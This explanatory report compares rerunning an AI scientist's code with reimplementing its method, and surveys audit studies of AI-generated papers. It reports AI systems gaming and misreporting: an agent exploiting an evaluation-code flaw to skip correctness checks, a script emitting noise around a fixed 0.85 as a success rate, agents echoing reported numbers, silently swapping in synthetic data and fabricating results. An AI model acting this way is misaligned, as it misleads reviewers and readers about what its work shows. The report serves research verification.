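# Rerunning an AI scientist's code versus reimplementing its method from the paper

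## The three checks and what each holds fixed

An AI scientist is a system of language-model agents that chooses experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and writes the paper. A language-model agent is a program in which a model like those behind chatbots takes actions, such as editing files or launching a computation. Machines that choose experiments are older than language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists Adam, a robot that generated hypotheses about yeast genetics and ran experiments to test them between 2004 and 2009. People supplied a logical model of the yeast and interpreted the results. Newer systems also write the paper. The AI Scientist, the subject of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates ideas, discards those too close to existing literature, runs experiments, plots the results and writes a manuscript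 in the style of a machine-learning conference paper, which an automated reviewer then assesses. It starts from either a code template or a script it writes itself.

### What the system hands over

A checker usually receives a paper and a repository. The supplied code is everything in the repository, including scripts, configuration files and stored results. The written description is the account of the data, method and evaluation in the paper and its appendices, without the code. The data may come in the same package or be in a public archive, and sometimes there are logs of what the agents did.

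A match between an AI scientist's paper and its code is only weak reassurance, because one system wrote both. If the system puts the wrong formula for a standard measure in the script and then describes the script accurately in the paper, the two will match despite the error. A mismatch is more informative, because it means either that the paper misdescribes the experiment or that the code does not do what the system set out to do.

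*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* covers data-to-paper, a 2024 system that takes a dataset and a goal and links the claims in its paper to the code. A reader can trace a number back to the calculation that produced it, but the link doesn't show whether that was the right calculation, and a model that reviews only the manuscript can't judge that.

### Rerun, reimplementation, conceptual replication

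The three checks differ in how much of the original work the checker keeps. In a rerun (also "computational reproduction"), the checker executes the supplied code on the same data to see whether it produces the reported numbers. In a reimplementation, the checker writes new code from the written description alone and runs it on the same data. In a conceptual replication, the checker tests the same claim with a different design, such as other data, another model or another measure.

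Suppose a household claims that turning the thermostat down at night cut its gas use by 12%. It shares a page explaining its method, the spreadsheet it used, and the daily meter readings.

| Check | Code | Data | Design | Who can do it | The household's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Supplied code | Same | Same | Any person or agent able to run it | Open the spreadsheet, recalculate, see whether 12% appears |
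| Reimplementation | New, from the written description | Same | Same, as far as the description goes | A person or agent who has not seen the code | Work out the saving from the readings and the page, with the spreadsheet closed |
| Conceptual replication | Usually new | Usually other | Different | A person or agent free to plan a new test | Turn the thermostat down in another house and measure there |

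Now suppose the spreadsheet leaves out a fortnight from before the change, when the family was away, and the page doesn't mention this. Recalculating from the spreadsheet gives 12% again. Someone working from the page includes the fortnight, gets a lower figure for the earlier gas use, and finds a smaller saving, say 9%. A trial in another house can show whether the saving occurs elsewhere, but it cannot reveal the missing fortnight. Leaving out the fortnight is an undocumented choice, meaning a decision that affects the result but is not stated in the paper. It is also hidden preprocessing, because it alters the data before the analysis begins.

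Someone other than the original system has to do the checking. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, Gundersen (2020) reserves "repeatability" for the case where the same investigators get the same result again, and an AI scientist that runs its own scripts twice before submitting has shown only repeatability. Definitions written for human teams leave open whether a second copy of the same model counts as a different investigator. Who does the check hardly matters for a rerun, but it matters a good deal for a reimplementation, because two copies of one model may well fill a gap in the description with the same guess, and their agreement would then hide the gap.

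Much of this work is in machine learning and uses its terms. Training data are the examples a model learns from, and test data are examples held back to measure how well it has learned. A metric is the rule for scoring the model's answers on the test data, such as the error rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws so that a run can be repeated.

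Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, work through a case that uses most of these. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that convolutional neural networks beat a plainer type of network at recognising handwritten digits. They published the paper and the images (the MNIST dataset) but no code. Anyone retesting the claim on those images must therefore reimplement the method, in the sense used here, by writing both networks anew, training them on the training images and comparing their error rates on the test images.

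Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which 16 identical training runs of one model ended with test accuracies between 9% and 99%. Fixing the seed removes this variation only if everything else stays the same. A reimplementation generally makes its random draws in a different order, so even the original seed leads to different numbers. Gundersen therefore distinguishes three degrees of agreement between results. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw outputs are identical (every digit image gets the same label as before), analysis reproducible if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and interpretation reproducible if the analysis differs too but still leads to the same conclusion.

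A rerun can aim for identical outputs, but a reimplementation can reasonably aim only for the same analysis leading to the same conclusion. Comparing raw outputs also requires having the original ones, and Gundersen and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of AI studies share theirs. An AI scientist that stores its results in the repository makes this comparison easier than most human authors do.

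### Other names for the same checks

None of these three names is standard, and the competing vocabularies contradict one another. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. A checker who reads that somebody has "replicated" an agent's paper should find out what that person did before drawing any conclusion.

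The worst source of confusion is that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, swapped the meanings of two badges it awards to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under version 1.0 of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the main results using, at least in part, the author's artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had done so without them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the swap was made to match usage in other sciences, on a recommendation that followed discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. ACM did not change the documents it had already badged, so badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the old meanings and later ones have the new. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 may therefore indicate little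 more than a rerun, while one from 2021 indicates that the other team used independently developed artifacts.

Even the current definitions do not fit reimplementation exactly. ACM counts input datasets as artifacts if the authors created them for the study. Under a strict reading, a team that writes its own code but uses such a dataset has not developed its artifacts "completely independently". This problem does not arise with a public dataset.

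Dreber and Johannesson (2025), in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics*, distinguish mainly between reproducibility, which uses the same data, and replicability, which uses new data. Reruns and reimplementations both count as reproducibility under this distinction. The working paper of the same title (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) separates them by defining five types. Computational reproducibility uses the original data and code, so it is a rerun. Recreate reproducibility works from the information in the paper without the analysis code, the exact dataset, or both. When only the code is missing, it is reimplementation as defined here. Robustness reproducibility keeps the data and tries other plausible analytical decisions. Direct replicability uses new data with the original design, and conceptual replicability uses new data with a different design.

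The last three types all count here as conceptual replication, because in each the checker deliberately changes part of the test. These changes range from mild to drastic, so a report of the check should state which one the checker made. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, apply the economists' division to agents. They gave language-model agents the data and an extracted description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, withheld the original code, and classed this as reimplementation.

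Gundersen instead classifies checks by the documentation available to the checker. R1 provides only the text, R2 the text and code, R3 the text and data, and R4 all three. A rerun uses R4 materials, and a reimplementation uses R3 materials, as in the MNIST case above. R1 also requires new code, but the checker must find or collect the data too, which brings it closer to conceptual replication. R2 also belongs with conceptual replication because the checker runs the supplied code on other data, though any bug in that code carries over.

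Rerunning an AI scientist's code on the same hardware can be useful because we don't already know that the reported numbers came from that code. If we did, the rerun would add nothing. Gundersen sees little if any value in such a rerun, which in his view means "only that someone else pushes a button", but the record in economics suggests otherwise. Dreber and Johannesson recount that in 1986 Dewald, Thursby and Anderson tried to recompute the results of 54 macroeconomics papers. They obtained data and code for nine and reproduced two.

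He also argues that repeating an experiment increases trust in its conclusion but adds no evidence for the hypothesis. Such evidence can come only from new and different experiments, which he calls "corroboration". The distinction is useful, but I think it is too sharp for this setting. If the main reason to doubt a hypothesis is that the agent may have botched the experiment, removing that doubt makes the hypothesis more credible.

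Desai and colleagues divide reproducibility into "dependent", which uses the original code and data, and "independent", which uses only the published description. These categories don't exactly match rerunning and reimplementation. Independent reproducibility excludes the original data as well as the code, and dependent reproducibility requires the checker to verify that the implementation is correct, as well as run the code. They call running the code without this verification "external repeatability" and give it little credit.

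Their example is a 2017 study whose authors claimed to identify suicidal thinking from brain scans with 91% accuracy. Verstynen and Kording found that information from the held-out data had influenced the choice of features, which substantially inflated the accuracy, and the paper was eventually retracted. Somebody had to examine what the code did to find this problem, because rerunning it would not by itself have exposed it.

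Looser usage is also common. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and uses "replicability" for a different team with different code "and/or" data, which covers both reimplementation and conceptual replication. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) notes that some researchers say "robust" when the data stay the same and the analysis or code changes. It also describes ACM's post-swap definition of reproducibility as inconsistent with its own, although the two definitions read nearly alike.

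The nearest equivalents are these:

| Scheme | Rerun | Reimplementation | Conceptual replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, badges to 14 May 2020 | Results Replicated | Results Reproduced | No separate badge |
| ACM, later badges | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated | No separate badge |
| Gundersen | R4 | R3 | R2, or corroboration |
| Desai and colleagues | External repeatability; dependent reproducibility if the checker also verifies the code | Independent reproducibility | Direct or conceptual replicability |
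| Dreber and Johannesson | Computational reproducibility | Recreate reproducibility | Robustness reproducibility; direct or conceptual replicability |
| Raff and colleagues | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |

### Two borderline cases

A checker may translate the supplied code into another programming language or library and run that instead. Desai and colleagues count a move from TensorFlow to PyTorch, two libraries for building neural networks, as reproduction as long as the experiment's design stays the same. In this report's terms, translation belongs with the rerun even though nearly all the code is new, because the translator learns the method from the original code and not from the paper. The translator therefore copies every undocumented choice. Someone who retypes the household's formulas into another spreadsheet program, for example, will leave out the same fortnight.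 Translation is a somewhat stronger check than plain execution, since it can reveal a result that depends on a quirk of one library, but it does not test whether the written description is sufficient.

The other case is a checker who starts from the paper, gets stuck, and looks at the code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers by hand. He excluded any paper whose source code he had seen before succeeding, because he no longer considered himself "a fully independent party". The same rule suits an AI scientist's paper. Work counts as reimplementation only if the checker has finalized the new code and its results before opening the supplied code. After that, the checker may read the supplied code, and will have to if they want to explain a difference.

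If the checker opened one file early to learn how the agent split the data, agreement no longer shows that the paper describes the split adequately, though it may still be informative about the parts the checker wrote unaided. The checker should record what was looked up and label the result a partly dependent check. Questions to the author need the same care. Raff wrote to authors for help and still counted the resulting implementations as independent, but an AI scientist with access to its repository can answer by reading out the code, which has the same effect as opening the file.

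## Rerunning the supplied code

A checker who plans both a rerun and a reimplementation should do the reimplementation first, or give the two jobs to different people, because rerunning the supplied code requires opening it, and seeing it could influence the reimplementation. The reported numbers may not come from the supplied code. The agent may have edited a script after copying its output into the manuscript, or the model that drafted the text may have put in a number that no script produced.

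### The procedure

1. List the claims before running anything. For each one, write down the numbers that support it, the script that should produce them, and how large a difference still counts as a match. A claim that one method beats another needs both numbers. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for coding agents trying to reproduce papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), prescribes the same order: first identify the claims, then log an attempt at each.

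2. Rebuild the software environment, meaning the programming language, libraries and system settings that the code depends on. Install the exact versions that the repository lists. If it lists only names, choose the versions that were current when the agent ran the experiment, and note the choice. Work in a container, a sealed package of software that behaves much the same on different machines. It also keeps code that no person has reviewed away from the checker's own files and passwords.

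3. Delete the stored results from the working copy: tables, figures, saved predictions and, if time allows, trained models. Otherwise a script can "reproduce" a table by reading it back from disk. The household's 12% would likewise survive any recalculation if somebody had typed it into the last cell as a plain number. If retraining a model would take too long, keep the trained model and record that the rerun covered only its evaluation.

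4. Run from the least processed data available. Suppose the household shares its raw meter readings and a cleaned file, and the spreadsheet uses the cleaned file. Recalculating from that file gives 12%. Going back to the raw readings shows whether any supplied formula turns one file into the other. If none does, somebody removed the fortnight by hand, and the supplied code is incomplete.

5. Use the original seeds first, to see whether the reported numbers come out, and then new ones, to see whether they depended on a lucky draw. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats an old one by 0.9 percentage points with seed 42. If the lead returns with seed 42 but vanishes with most of ten other seeds, the agent reported its number correctly and the claim is still weak.

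6. Record a verdict for each claim. It is matched if the fresh number falls within the tolerance set in step 1, and mismatched if the code ran properly and the number falls outside it. It is blocked if the checker could not complete the run, for example because data are missing. A blocked claim is an unchecked claim, and the verdict is not evidence against it.

If the checker is an agent, the numbers in the paper need the same treatment as the stored results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents sometimes returned a paper's reported numbers when missing materials prevented a rerun. It is safer to tell the agent which quantities to compute, withhold their reported values, and compare the two sets of numbers afterwards.

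Dong and colleagues' own audit of 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference shows why "blocked" needs to be a separate verdict. An agent tried to regenerate 133 tables and figures, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It produced fresh output for 48 and failed on 85. A second agent then reviewed the evidence and decided that the authors didn't need to clarify or repair anything for 68 of the 85 failures. A full experiment may take longer than the time limit, or use data that the authors cannot release. The second agent did call for clarification or repair in three of the 48 successful runs.

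The authors filled in a form that gave the agent the script for each table and figure, the exact command, the expected output and running time, and the tolerance. To test the form's effect, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on the ten papers for which human reviewers had approved requests to the authors. The agent called for action in 72% of its assessments with the form blank, against 58% with it filled in. The form clearly changes what a checker treats as a fault, though the experiment doesn't establish which of the extra calls for action were wrong. Anyone who commissions work from an AI scientist can require such a form along with the paper, but the checker must still confirm that the named script computes the reported number.

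### Which repairs are allowed

Supplied code often needs some repair before it runs on another machine. If a repair would have changed the results on the original machine, the checker is now running a different experiment.

| Change | Still a rerun? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File paths, folder names, login details | Yes | The computation stays the same |
| Installing a missing package or restoring the version the agent used | Yes | This rebuilds the original environment |
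| Moving to a newer package because the old one no longer installs | Yes, with a note | Default settings may differ between versions |
| Fewer training steps, or a sample of the data, to save time | No | The model learns less, or the score covers fewer cases |
| Another language model in place of a withdrawn one | No | The claim may hold for one model and fail for another |
| Correcting an error in the metric | No | The original number came from the faulty version |
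| Writing a missing script from the paper's description | No | That part is now a reimplementation |

Correcting an error is worthwhile only in a second run, after the checker has recorded a verdict on the code as supplied. Dong and colleagues' agent worked on a copy of each repository and saved its edits with each numbered attempt, so authors and reviewers could see what had changed.

Agents that set out to repair the supplied code can end up substituting a different experiment. *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant's logbook from the Hugging Face effort, describes a test on 10 problems of whether extra attempts let a language model solve more of them. The logbook defends this test as a "faithful API-accessible proxy" for what language-model papers usually claim, on the grounds that it needs no model weights, training or special hardware. It reports two "toy-scale" results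 and no verified ones. The "toy-scale" label is honest, but the right verdict on the paper's original experiment would be that it was blocked.

### Why the numbers can differ when nothing is wrong

Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of their sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most neural-network computation, splits a long sum among parallel threads, which can finish in a different order on each run. Training magnifies the effect because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. After many thousands of steps, two runs with the same seed may label some test images differently.

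Rerunning the code on a different GPU model or with a new library version can change the results, because either may use a different algorithm for the same operation. A new library version may also change a default setting or how a seed generates random numbers. A typical machine-learning script draws random numbers through several libraries, each with its own seed, so results can also vary if the agent fixed only one. The quickest way to diagnose this is to run the code twice with the same seed on the same machine. If the results differ, the checker can't expect an exact match and needs to set a tolerance instead.

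Code that relies on a remote language model is harder to rerun. Many AI scientists run experiments on a commercial model over the internet, and its answers can vary even when it is set to always pick the most likely next word. One reason is that the provider's servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of the arithmetic. The provider may also update the model under the same name, or withdraw it.

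Saved responses are a partial remedy. If the agent logged every answer it received from the model, the checker can feed those answers to the rest of the code and rerun the scoring and analysis. The report should mention this exception to the rule about deleting stored results, because the verdict then covers only the steps after the model answered.

Such logs are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI scientists and related systems, examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% release code but only 38% release seeds or execution traces (records of what happened during a run). These are percentages of systems rather than papers, so a system counted as releasing code may still have a paper whose scripts are missing. The sample includes a few older or laboratory-based systems, but the same pattern holds among the 22 from the era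 of language models.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

A rerun uses the supplied evaluation script, so if the script measures the wrong thing, the rerun will too. Dong and colleagues illustrate their audit with an invented case in which a paper's table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) of two models as 0.80 and 0.60. The supplied script averages the squared errors but omits the square root, so it prints 0.64 and 0.36, and the rerun reveals the mistake. If the table had instead reported 0.64 and 0.36 as the RMSEs, the rerun would have reproduced the table without revealing the mistake.

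Rerunning the code reveals the error only because the paper contains the right numbers. An AI scientist would probably have copied its table from the script's output. The paper would then list 0.64 and 0.36 under "RMSE", the rerun would print the same numbers, and the checker would record two matches.

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, had a similar problem with the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents it announced in February 2025 that writes kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Sakana claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch. Outside users tested them, and one reported a result about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct output. Rerunning that code would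 presumably have shown the same speed-ups, because the flaw was in the code that measured them.

A checker can test for scoring errors with little extra work by giving the evaluation script a few inputs whose correct score is obvious. Perfect predictions should get full marks, random guesses should score at chance level, and a deliberately broken kernel should fail. These tests go beyond a rerun but need only the supplied code. They won't detect code that uses a different method from the one in the paper. Finding that requires comparing the code with the text.

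### How often reruns succeed, and who can do them

Even experts often fail to reproduce a paper's results when they have its code and data. In *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues note that participants in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge failed on over a third of the papers despite having both.

A failed reproduction may also be the checker's fault. In a social science experiment reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The reproduction rate was 94% for teams that worked without AI, 91% for teams that could use ChatGPT as they liked, and 37% for teams that had to let ChatGPT do the work.

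In the working paper *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), each team had seven hours to check one of 12 published studies and was given its code and data. Members of an AI-led team could not read the article, the data or the code. They passed everything to ChatGPT and could adjust only file paths and the software environment without its help. The organisers had already reproduced every chosen result with minimal changes, such as new file paths, so the AI-led teams' failures came from their checking. A journal would have been wrong to treat any of these failures as a sign of a faulty paper.

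Those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the 37% as probably a lower bound on what AI can do. They also found that the teams without AI detected significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams, even though the two groups reproduced the numbers about equally often. This finding may hold for longer than the 37%, and it suggests that reproducing a number and noticing errors in it are separate skills.

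Agents have become much better at rerunning supplied code. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues built CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a published paper's code and data, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the output. It contains 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In 2024 the best agent completed 21% of the tasks at the hardest level. In December 2025 Kapoor announced that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had scored 78% under automatic grading and 95% after he and his colleagues corrected grading errors by hand, and he declared the benchmark solved. But the papers came from a platform that hosts code in a runnable form, and Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues kept only those they could reproduce. A high score therefore shows that an agent can operate working code, but is weaker evidence that it can cope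 with a broken repository.

SAI Labs, a company that Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, used agents to examine all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, roughly the top 0.7% of submissions. The agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the output with the papers claim by claim. They completed 105 full reruns, reproducing more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. The fullest account of the study is 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu whose title means "OpenAI researcher: we've all stopped reading papers".

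Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports the same figures of 34 and eight, but out of a total of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. With either total, fewer than a tenth of the papers passed the 80% mark.

The other nine-tenths are not necessarily wrong, because much of the shortfall came from experiments that were not completed. The median paper had about 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, but the median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI Labs left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or exceeded its hardware. Huxiu lists code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions and broken dependencies among the common problems, along with output that differed from the paper. Four papers relied on models that their providers had withdrawn.

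Some of the faults were substantive. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither that model nor a script to compute the scores.

Such gaps are common even when authors share code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Although 87% released code, the auditing agent could find code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of the 100 papers. A public repository can run without errors and still lack the script for an important table.

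Different checkers can also reach different verdicts on the same paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the Hugging Face effort, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers over 19 days. An automated judge assessed their logbooks and found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and full reproduction in 266. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Not all of these attempts were reruns, since many papers came without code. According to Dong and colleagues, the organisers had to withdraw one accusation against a paper after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. A mismatch should be checked again, preferably by someone else, before anyone reports it as an error.

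Humans wrote all these papers, so the rates may not apply to AI scientists. An agent that shares its entire working directory should omit fewer files, though calls to remote models could easily offset that advantage.

### Is a rerun worth the trouble?

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science* (2009), the machine-learning researcher Chris Drummond argued that a rerun, which he called "replicability", provides little evidence for a result. In his view, a repeated experiment is persuasive because of what differs from the original. If the result survives a change of code, data or equipment, the original code, data or equipment was not responsible for it, and the more the second experiment differs, the more it can show. A rerun deliberately avoids differences, so it rules out very little. Drummond accepted that it might catch outright fraud, but he didn't think this justified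 making every author prepare and submit code.

Roger Peng, a biostatistician, argued in *Reproducible Research in Computational Science* (2011) that independent replication is a better test than rerunning code, but that a large study may cost too much or take too long to repeat. For such studies, he proposed access to data and code as an attainable minimum standard, between a paper that readers must take on trust and a full replication. His case rests as much on letting others read the code and explore the analysis as on letting them rerun it.

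In *The case for open computer programs* (2012), Darrel Ince, Leslie Hatton and John Graham-Cumming argued that descriptions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and that even a precise one leaves room for programming errors and differences in numerical arithmetic. This is a problem for Drummond's preferred test, which assumes that a second team can work from the published description. On their view, interpreting this more independent check requires the original program, because nobody can find out why two implementations disagree without the source code.

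Drummond's objection, like Gundersen's, is strongest when readers already trust that the reported numbers came from the code, and readers of an AI scientist's paper have no such assurance. His complaint about the work involved is also weaker here, because the agent has already written the scripts and no researcher has to spend a week tidying them up. His remaining argument is the RMSE table, which would match on every rerun.

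## Comparing the code with the paper's description

*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a paper that reports a success rate of 85.5% for its method. The paper was submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with an AI system as main author. It defines success rate as the share of episodes in which the method reaches its goal within a step limit, but its evaluation script just adds random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any episodes. A rerun would print something close to 85%, and the checker would record a match, because the reported number did come from the supplied code.

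The mislabelled RMSE table is a milder fault of the same kind. So a checker has to compare the code with the paper's text as well as run it. A checker who also plans to reimplement the method should do that before reading or rerunning the code.

### What counts as a discrepancy

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, define a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict between the method a publication describes and the one in its code, "such that the code does not faithfully reproduce the reported method". The conflict must be meaningful, which for them means that it alters the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They distinguish three types, shown here with the household's gas readings:

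| Type | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | The page describes a correction for average outdoor temperature, and the spreadsheet uses the overnight low |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | The spreadsheet drops the fortnight when the family was away |
| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | The page describes a temperature correction, and no cell makes one |

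Their example of a difference concerns FiLM, a way of letting one input to a neural network adjust how the network handles another. In the paper's description, two small networks use the second input to compute a scale σ and a shift μ, which turn a layer's output f, a list of numbers, into σ·f + μ. The code first puts both σ and μ through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Both versions run without an error message, but the coded layer can only shrink a number and then raise it by less than 1, while the layer described in the paper can enlarge a number, reverse its sign or shift it in either direction.

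Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs because they consider a bug independent of the paper's scientific description. They also exclude routine engineering, such as adding a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can select the paper's values through a configuration file or a command. These exclusions suit a benchmark, but a checker shouldn't adopt all of them. The missing square root in the RMSE script is a bug that also contradicts the text, so it belongs in the report. A checker also can't assume that the agent used the paper's settings just because a configuration file permits them.

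### The procedure

1. Break the paper's account into statements that the code can confirm or contradict, with one fact in each. Take the sentence "We trained on all 20,000 examples for ten epochs and report the mean error rate over five seeds" (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It contains at least four statements: the training set has 20,000 examples, training lasts ten epochs, the score is an error rate on the test data, and the figure is a mean of five runs. Note where each statement appears and which reported numbers depend on it. ReAgent, an auditing system that Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, built for agents' papers, makes a similar record of every claim, with its dataset, metric, settings and reported result.

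2. Find the lines that produce each number. It is usually quickest to work backwards from the table, to the script that writes it, the function that computes the score, and the file that this function reads. Read the body of each function, because its name and comments may describe what the agent planned to write.

3. Confirm that the program executes those lines. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent whose task was to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correcting code. Its program contains a genuine search, but runs it only if somebody turns on a switch outside the program, and the switch is off by default. With the switch off, the program writes out an answer stored in the script. A comment in the file explains all this openly. A checker who found the search function and ticked off the statement would still be wrong.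 A coverage tool, which lists the lines that a program executed, settles the matter in one run. Another way is to break the function deliberately: if the number stays the same, the function didn't produce it.

4. Compare the data, the method, the settings and the metric. For the data, print the number of records after loading and again after every filter. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientists that sometimes used part of the supplied dataset, or made up a new one, without mentioning it in the paper. In some of these tests Luo and colleagues had flipped a fifth of the test labels, so that an honest score could hardly exceed 80%, and two runs reported 100%. For the method, compare each formula and the order of the steps. For the settings, print the values in force during the run, since a command may override what the script lists.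 For the metric, check both the formula and which examples it scores.

5. Read in the other direction. Go through the code, list the steps that could change a result, and look for each one in the paper. Someone who starts from the household's page will find every statement on it confirmed, since the page is accurate as far as it goes. Only someone who starts from the spreadsheet will notice the skipped rows. Most code needs no mention in a paper, so the list will need pruning, and what to prune depends on the claim. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, give the example of code that stores a model's numbers at 8-bit precision. A paper on compressing models must report that step, while a paper on a new architecture for classification can probably leave it out.

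6. Record a verdict for each statement, together with the passage, the file and the line. Liu and colleagues use "matched", "partial", "mismatch" and "unfound". Reread the passage before recording a mismatch. If the paper has only "we normalised the data", and the checker expected one standard formula and found another, the code doesn't contradict the paper. The authors left the formula open, so this is an undocumented choice.

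A checker can do most of this comparison even when the experiment can't be rerun. In one repository that Shen and colleagues examined, a file that should have held the trained model contained a web page instead, so the full experiment could not run. They could still establish that the code followed the documented method.

### How many discrepancies a model finds

Checking a whole repository against a paper is slow, so it is natural to give the task to a language model. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested how well this works on 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. GitHub users had reported 42 of them as issues, and the other 50 came from reports by people who had tried to reproduce published work. Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 (46.7%).

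The discrepancies the models reported were mostly real. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' additional reports by hand and pooled all the valid discrepancies into a list of 129. GPT-5 found 51% of these, and 88% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41%, and 95% of its reports were correct. A discrepancy that such a model reports is therefore worth checking, but an empty list is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

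Code omissions were the easiest type to find, because the paper describes the step that is missing. Paper omissions were the hardest, because the reader has to pick out the missing step from hundreds of details in the code that a paper can safely leave out. The models also did worse on longer papers and code, and most did worst on the most recent papers, which were less likely to be in their training data. This is discouraging for checking an AI scientist's work, because its paper is never in the training data of the model that checks it.

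Liu and colleagues' system, Dude, divides the job among several agents. Some read the paper and others read the code, and they search in both directions, as in steps 1 and 5 above. Using GPT-5.4, Dude found 74 of the same 92 discrepancies (80.4%).

Dividing the work improved the results, though by less than the jump from 46.7% suggests. The two studies used different language models to judge whether a reported discrepancy matched a known one, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych did not test GPT-5.4. The fair comparison is with GPT-5.4 working alone under Liu and colleagues' judge. It found 58.7% of the known discrepancies, or 54, so dividing the work added 20. With DeepSeek V4, the share found rose from 52.2% to 75.0%. Across four models, the average gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points.

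Simply telling a single GPT-5.4 agent to search in both directions raised its score only to 64.1%. A plain division of labour among several agents reached 75.0%, but they raised many more false alarms, and the share of correct reports fell from 92% to 74%. Dude kept that share at 94% with two safeguards that a human checker can copy. Its agents go back to the passage before they declare a mismatch, and they discard code that has no bearing on the paper's contribution. (These shares leave out valid discrepancies that were missing from the original list of 92.)

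Dude still missed 18 of the 92 discrepancies, and somebody had already noticed all 92. Discrepancies that nobody has noticed may be harder to find. Liu and colleagues also ran Dude on 20 recent conference papers, where it reported 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones. The single agent reported 29 valid and three invalid. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain, so we can't tell what share Dude found.

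### How common discrepancies are in agents' papers

People wrote most of the papers in those tests, but Chen and colleagues studied 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. They took 30 each from The AI Scientist and two other automated systems, MLR-Agent and FARS, and 54 from Agents4Science, where people also contributed to the work. A coding agent extracted 6,978 claims from the papers, counting each numerical result and figure label as one. It then read each paper and its code to check the claims, and ran experiments for those it couldn't settle by reading.

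The agent verified 50.0% of the claims and could not decide on 28.8%. It classed the remaining 21.2%, or 1,479 claims, as fabricated:

| Label | Claims | Share of all claims | Most common reason within the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | 99 | 1.4% | Synthetic data in place of the real data described (64.6%) |
| Experiment fabrication | 1,174 | 16.8% | Simulated or fixed values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%) |
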